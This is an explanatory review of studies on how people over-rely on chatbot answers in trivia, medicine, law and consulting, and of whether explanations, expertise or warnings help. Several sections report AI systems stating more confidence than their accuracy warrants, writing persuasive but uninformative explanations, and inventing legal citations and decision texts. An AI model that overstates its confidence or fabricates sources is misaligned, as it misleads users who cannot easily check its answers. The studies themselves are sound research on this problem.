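### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the US. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions with one model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models normally write.

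The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants didn't see these probabilities.

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's area under the ROC curve and the model's. In the table, "matched wording" refers to the second experiment, described below.

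| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Area under the curve: the model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Area under the curve: people, normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Area under the curve: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

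With normal explanations, people were much worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, the calibration gap nearly disappeared, but people were still as far behind the model at telling correct answers from wrong ones as they had been with the other two.

The choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they normally are. To get questions on which the model's confidence varied widely, the researchers included many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about equally accurate on the full set of questions and on those selected.

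An area of 0.59 is only slightly more useful than guessing. In the earlier example, Ana accepted 16 of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers by choosing at random, and Ben accepted 4 by choosing well. A person with an area of 0.59 who accepted the same total number of answers would accept about 14 wrong ones. Someone who could see the model's own confidence, with an area of 0.75, would accept about 11. These estimates assume that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

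Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%, so disagreeing with the model didn't make their answers more accurate.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. The wording strongly affected how much people believed the answers. A confident tone can therefore mislead people when it is unrelated to accuracy.

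The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. The models' own confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did.

No participant used a model whose wording matched its confidence throughout, although UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence from the start. People who used such a model for months might learn to pay more attention to its expressions of uncertainty, or stop noticing them.

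The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the area was 0.65 instead of 0.69 and the calibration error was 0.20 instead of 0.15. Both averages are still better than the results with normal explanations.

Matched wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment they could look it up, so matched wording would probably help more.

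### Longer explanations and explanations that argue for the answer

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy.

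Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write explanations that are too convincing. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model that has already given an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it. The researchers didn't test either idea.

All three models are now several generations old, but a study with a newer one found much the same weakness. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

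The researchers divided people into five groups of 25, who saw different material alongside the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
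| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The group that saw an explanation arguing for the answer is the closest match to Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment. Its results correspond to an area of about 0.58, almost the same as the 0.59 and 0.60 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because people gave yes-or-no judgements instead of percentages.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as with arguments on both sides. With no explanation, the gap was 6 points. Palod and colleagues call full reasoning and supportive explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a sharper contrast than their figures show.

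The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", which was highest when people saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so 7-point differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence of how poorly people judged the answers overall than of which explanation is best.

People judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues suspect that fluent reasoning persuades people because it resembles the steps an expert would write. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

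### A conversational manner

A chatbot's conversational style can affect how much people believe its answers, even when it gives no extra reasons to believe them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a wrong answer, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style.

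People found the more conversational answers more credible, according to the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers think a conversational reply seems tailored to the user and makes people forget their usual reservations about machines. McVerry doesn't report how large the effect was.

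Since every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes it harder to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The style might make all answers more believable, including correct ones.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. They gave people either no way to check, a small warning icon, an optional button or a button that they had to press before continuing. Nearly half of the people with the optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, though those who chose to press the optional one may have been more doubtful already.

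Other studies of style have had mixed results. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found in two experiments that information seemed more credible in a conversation than in an online encyclopedia. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were more likely to agree with wrong answers from a warm chatbot, although that estimate was imprecise. But *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that presenting information as a language model's answer didn't make it more credible overall. People also rated true health information as more credible than false in every format.

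That last finding is consistent with the poor results in Steyvers and colleagues' study, because many people know something about health, while most couldn't answer that study's exam questions. Someone who already knows that ginger doesn't cure cancer can reject an answer that says it does without relying on the answer's style.

### Do people surrender their judgement?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning, which they call "cognitive surrender". Their data come from 1,372 people who answered seven questions that had tempting wrong answers.

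In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered questions without AI, while 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. People with access opened the chat for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

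People without AI answered 46% of the questions correctly. People with access to a chatbot got 71% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including questions where they never opened it. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but people with access still averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it. By these figures, access would help on average if the chatbot were right more than about 36% of the time. However, average confidence rose from 65% to 77%, more than accuracy did.

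People followed 80% of the wrong answers, but many would have given the same answers alone. Someone might wrongly decide that the ball costs 10 cents, then open the chat and find the same answer there. Shaw and Nave would count that as surrender, even though the chat didn't change the person's answer.

Access to a chatbot that gave a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and people opened the chat for 53% of those questions. If access made no difference when the chat stayed closed, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in an estimated 27 of every 100 opened chats. People followed its wrong answer in 80 of those 100, so in about 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

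The experiments also recorded people's answers but not how much thought went into them. Someone who followed ChatGPT may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing, or may have expected it to be good at such questions, which would usually be reasonable.

People could also become more careful. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% among the others, and followed slightly more of the right ones. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, even though they could earn money for being right and regularly saw that the chatbot made mistakes.

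The data therefore show a lot of overreliance, but not that people stop thinking. Seven puzzles also can't establish an even broader claim by Shaw and Nave, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decision making as much as intuition and deliberation do.

There is stronger evidence that an AI answer can stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately used a model that nearly always got these details wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

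People declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they had access to it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, people with no money at stake reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. They answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it.

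The fall from 28% to 10% means that the AI also led people away from answers they would have got right. The size of the fall depends on the study's choice of an AI that gave bad advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

### Is the model's own confidence a better guide?

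Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. The probabilities had areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78, which fall within the range that Yona and colleagues reported in 2026. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. They can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but its reply may be much less reliable.

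The training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to make its confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by about 5 points, but the average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and a possible answer, and changed only whether the answer appeared in the model's message or the user's. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's message. The difference was 27 points when the model had to choose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to a number.

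A user who wants a second opinion can present the chatbot's answer as their own and ask how likely it is to be right, instead of asking the chatbot how sure it is of its answer. In the experiment, this reduced the chatbot's overconfidence without retraining.

The six models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the best models of late 2026 may behave differently. The researchers also asked each model about all four options, three of which were wrong, whereas a chatbot user normally asks only about the answer the chatbot chose. The errors could therefore be smaller in everyday use.

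An overconfident model's stated confidence can still help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one is badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. A user who had seen many of its answers checked could learn to distrust answers given at 95%, but someone asking a single question would probably believe the answer at either level.

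A model's internal activity can also indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it answered questions, then used a simple statistical method to predict from that activity how often the model would answer each question correctly over repeated attempts. The predictions were well calibrated, even without asking the model about its confidence. The activity that tracked accuracy was almost entirely separate from the activity that determined the model's stated confidence. The researchers brought stated confidence closer to real accuracy by adjusting the model's internal activity, which users can't do from a chat window.

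## Do expertise and high stakes make reliance more careful?

Experience helps people reject a model's wrong answers, but experts still accept many of them. It is less clear whether high stakes make people more careful.

People say they are careful with serious matters. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Most of the trainees had come across hallucinations. But three recalled cases where a model's answer could easily have influenced them too much. Interviews can't show how often this happened.

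### Why high stakes may not change whom people believe

Some users in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they trust ChatGPT less when more is at stake. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that tested this by comparing high-risk and low-risk topics. Medical studies, for example, use only medical questions, so they can't show whether people would have been less careful with questions about films.

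There is also a reason to expect high stakes to have only a weak effect on reliance. Suppose a patient thinks the chatbot has a chance *m* of being right and her own guess has a chance *s*. If a mistake does harm *L*, her expected harm is (1 − *m*) × *L* if she follows the chatbot and (1 − *s*) × *L* if she follows her own guess. She should follow the chatbot whenever *m* is greater than *s*, however large *L* is. High stakes give her a good reason to check the answer or call a doctor, but if she can do neither, they give her no reason to trust her own guess more.

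This changes if one kind of mistake is worse than another. Going to hospital with a harmless headache wastes an evening, while staying at home with a brain haemorrhage can be fatal. A sensible patient would need much stronger evidence to accept advice to stay at home than advice to go to hospital.

The people Shaw and Nave paid for right answers rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they also learned their results immediately, so the payment may have had little effect.

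### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 UK adults on written descriptions of ten medical problems. Each person read one or two descriptions as though the symptoms were their own. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

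When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

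Much of the models' advantage disappeared during the conversation, and more disappeared after it:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named during a conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the person afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

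The first loss came partly from what people told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person added symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left little room for other explanations. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

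The second loss came from how people used the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed afterwards, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. So people again barely distinguished relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

Hallucinations explain only part of the poor results, because in many cases the model named a relevant condition and the person left it out. That is closer to underreliance than overreliance. A few people were more methodical. One appeared to hold back some symptoms and later use them to test the model's suggestions.

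Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so the same chatbots were more useful to a user that described the symptoms and read the answers differently. That is still far below the 94.9% the chatbots reached without a conversation, so having to converse lowered accuracy a lot even for a capable user.

The results are less dramatic for the decision about what to do, which matters most to a patient. The models alone were wrong nearly half the time, and Llama 3's score of 48.8% was not clearly better than the score of the people who used it. Participants received a flat £2.25 and weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic.

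The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a problem was. The study had no human users.

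Other recent studies do involve people, and mainly address the first loss. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom checker in the Fitbit app, to test whether a chatbot that asks follow-up questions produces a more accurate list of possible conditions than one that lets the user lead. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a plain chatbot with two that guide people in preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, and more of the people who had them felt prepared. A better conversation should recover some of what people lost in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but feeling prepared doesn't show that someone can recognize a wrong suggestion.

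### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors don't always benefit much from a language model, even though they know what to tell it and have the training to judge its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have missed or rejected a lot of good advice.

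The clearest evidence on experience comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
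|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The advice was a simulated category score with no explanation, so a language model that gives reasons for its answer could have a different effect.

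*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists with real output from GPT-4. When the model explained its reasoning step by step, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in over 90% of the cases where it was right and 30% of the cases where it was wrong. This gap of about 60 percentage points is much wider than the 21-point gap among the high-school graduates who judged a model's exam answers after reading its reasoning. The comparison somewhat overstates the radiologists' advantage, because they would have reached many of the right diagnoses without help.

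Colleagues of these radiologists did worse when given a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the model's first choice was wrong, they still gave it as their diagnosis in 63–80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five seems complete. Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer about a rare blood disease often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, even when they read the reasoning. Few doctors have seen many cases of such diseases, so they have little knowledge to check the reasoning against.

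Doctors can reach the same wrong diagnosis as a model without following it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could allow for this because its software recorded the AI's suggestions even when the doctor couldn't see them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 39% of the time if they didn't. Seeing the suggestion may therefore have caused only 17 of every 56 shared mistakes, and the difference could be due to chance.

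Overall, the AI seemed to help. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. But doctors without the AI couldn't look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the tool.

Clinicians can also doubt advice and follow it anyway, as the students with an always-wrong adviser did. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

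*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging result. Cardiologists made fewer errors overall when they worked with a medical model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and usually caught them. Many were easy to check, such as a finding that didn't appear in the patient's scan report. Because the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

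### Invented citations in court

Courts keep finding citations to cases that a model invented, even though lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and anyone can look up whether a case exists. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

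The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, though some of it may disappear as more decisions are found. The list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If courts issued the second quarter's decisions at an even pace, only about 700 of those cases date from that period and the rest are older.

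Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people responsible were representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of confirmed or suspected British cases to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Someone fighting for their job in an employment tribunal has a lot at stake but may not know where to look up a case. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes. For that, we would need to know how many people in each group use AI.

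It is harder to explain why lawyers don't check. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so checking would have been harder for them than usual. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them, asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and submitted the text it made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

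Some lawyers may not think of themselves as relying on a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17–33% of the time, though other lawyers may assume such specialist software is safe.

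Ignorance of the risks explains lawyers' use of false citations less well now than it did in 2023. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that publicity about the New York case would deter lawyers from making the same mistake, and calls that hope naive. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". But even a lawyer who knows from experience that chatbots are unreliable, as many in Anthropic's interviews did, can fail to suspect a particular citation, particularly if many earlier ones turned out to be real.

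These cases show that overreliance happens even in a profession with strong reasons to avoid it. They don't show how common it is, because a lawyer who catches an invented citation before filing leaves no public record. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms used AI at work, so the cases on Charlotin's list probably come from a very large amount of AI-assisted work. Charlotin doesn't "think there are that many cases, all things considered".

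A change in the number of cases also doesn't show whether lawyers have become more careful. Suppose lawyers draft 100,000 documents with AI, 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation, and lawyers miss 5% of those faulty drafts, so 500 get filed. If better models reduce the 10% to 2% but lawyers now miss 25%, the number filed is still 500, even though each faulty draft is five times as likely to be filed.

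### Consultants and programmers

Professional skill doesn't reliably protect office workers either. In a field experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave well-educated consultants from Boston Consulting Group tasks that resembled their normal work. Some tasks suited GPT-4, and one was designed to be beyond it. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

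Programmers can find many of a model's errors by running its code, but code that runs well may still have a security hole. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who over-relies on a model by accepting insecure code despite having the expertise to recognise the problem. An experienced programmer who has caught dozens of ordinary bugs could reasonably believe they are good at checking AI's work and still accept such code. Surveys of developers' distrust don't measure how often this happens.

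### Subject knowledge, AI training and self-confidence

Expertise can mean knowing the subject, knowing how models fail, or being sure of oneself. Knowing the subject has the strongest evidence of the three for helping people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The mammogram study supports this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more senior trainees in breast imaging had about 90% lower odds of being swayed by a model's misleading risk estimates. That study had only about 20 trainees, so the true effect could be much smaller. Subject knowledge probably helps because people can compare the model's answer with their own.

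General training in AI seems to offer much less protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had taken a course on AI scored about 14 points lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors than when all were right. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Doctors who also saw accuracy ratings for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, so their training had left room for improvement.

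Knowing where a particular model fails seems more useful than knowing that models fail in general. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. This makes sense, because people who have read such a description know which answers to doubt. Chatbot users can't be given a complete description, however, because nobody has a full list of a chatbot's weaknesses.

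Even direct experience may not teach people where an AI is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, although all were equally sensitive. Physicians gave the treatment and saw the results, but struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

Self-confidence makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong, and Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that it is often misplaced. Attitudes to AI similarly affect how readily people accept advice without helping them identify which advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes influenced how readily they accepted an AI's recommendations in 10 of 11 studies.

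Self-confidence may be why experts sometimes reject good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested doctors with an AI that diagnoses ear diseases from images. The table covers the cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| | Disagreements with the AI | Rejected its diagnosis | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 34% | 11 of 26 |
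| Senior residents | 187 | 16% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 20% | 8 of 48 |

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as the senior residents, but were no more likely to be right when they did. They were still right more often than the junior residents, whose rejections were right only one time in six. These comparisons are rough because there were so few rejections. Doctors of all levels who accepted the AI's diagnosis were right 96% of the time.

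*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar weakness among specialists who examine the oesophagus. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were also more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it. Both of these systems analyse images and don't write explanations, so experts might treat a language model differently. But an expert who is used to being right has less reason to listen to any adviser, and ignoring advice will do more harm as models overtake experts on more tasks.

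## Do general warnings about errors change what people do?

General warnings can help people spot false statements, but there is little evidence that they change what people do with a chatbot's answers. The best-known warning appears with every ChatGPT conversation: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The most direct way to test whether such a reminder changes reliance is to show it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Four studies have done this using different tasks, and their results differ.

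### Spotting false answers

The most encouraging result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six were subtly false and six were obviously false. The researchers had the model write the false answers. For example, when the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtle falsehood was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green.

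Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The warning raised the share of subtle falsehoods that people detected from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious ones from 48% to 57%. True answers scored an average of 4.0 with or without the warning, so the warned group was slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious of every answer.

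The improvement was small, since warned participants still missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods, which are probably closer to real hallucinations than obvious ones like a neon green sun. Participants could also click buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. Those who saw the warning clicked dislike on more of the false answers, but they liked and shared about as many of them as participants who saw no warning.

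### The standard ChatGPT notice

Two studies tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, they read an argument for the other, labelled as coming from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. Half of the students saw the warning displayed prominently with the argument.

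Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The study was too small to rule out that the notice either halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half as much weight as people gave advice in similar earlier experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce.

The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The title's claim that warnings "fail" is therefore too strong. In this study, the notice had no detectable effect on people who were already ignoring most of the advice, but it might still affect people who follow nearly all of it.

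In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied readers who had no answer of their own to defend. In their first experiment, 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone, which ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society", and how far they trusted AI-generated information.

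One group saw the standard ChatGPT notice after the article, and it had no detectable effect on their trust in AI or on how much the article influenced them. Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had read no warning.

In a second experiment with 620 people, the article included invented experts and statistics, and the warning passage was longer and mentioned that AI can invent both. The warning again lowered trust in AI. This time the article seemed to influence warned readers slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. A correction after the article, which told readers that its evidence was largely wrong and gave some criticisms of the theory, reduced its influence. But the effects of the correction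 and the warning didn't differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't prove that the correction worked better. Only readers who got both had views that were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

These results show again that trust and reliance can change independently. Nobody read an accurate article about trickle-down economics, so a warning that made readers reject everything would have appeared effective. The results therefore can't show whether warnings help people tell accurate information from inaccurate information.

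### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, measured both kinds of mistake. They had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the US law-school entrance test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time. Participants could earn a small bonus for correct answers.

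One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context. A third saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer. The table shows results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

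| | Overreliance | Underreliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 90% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 38% | 48% | 86% |
| Answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 79% |

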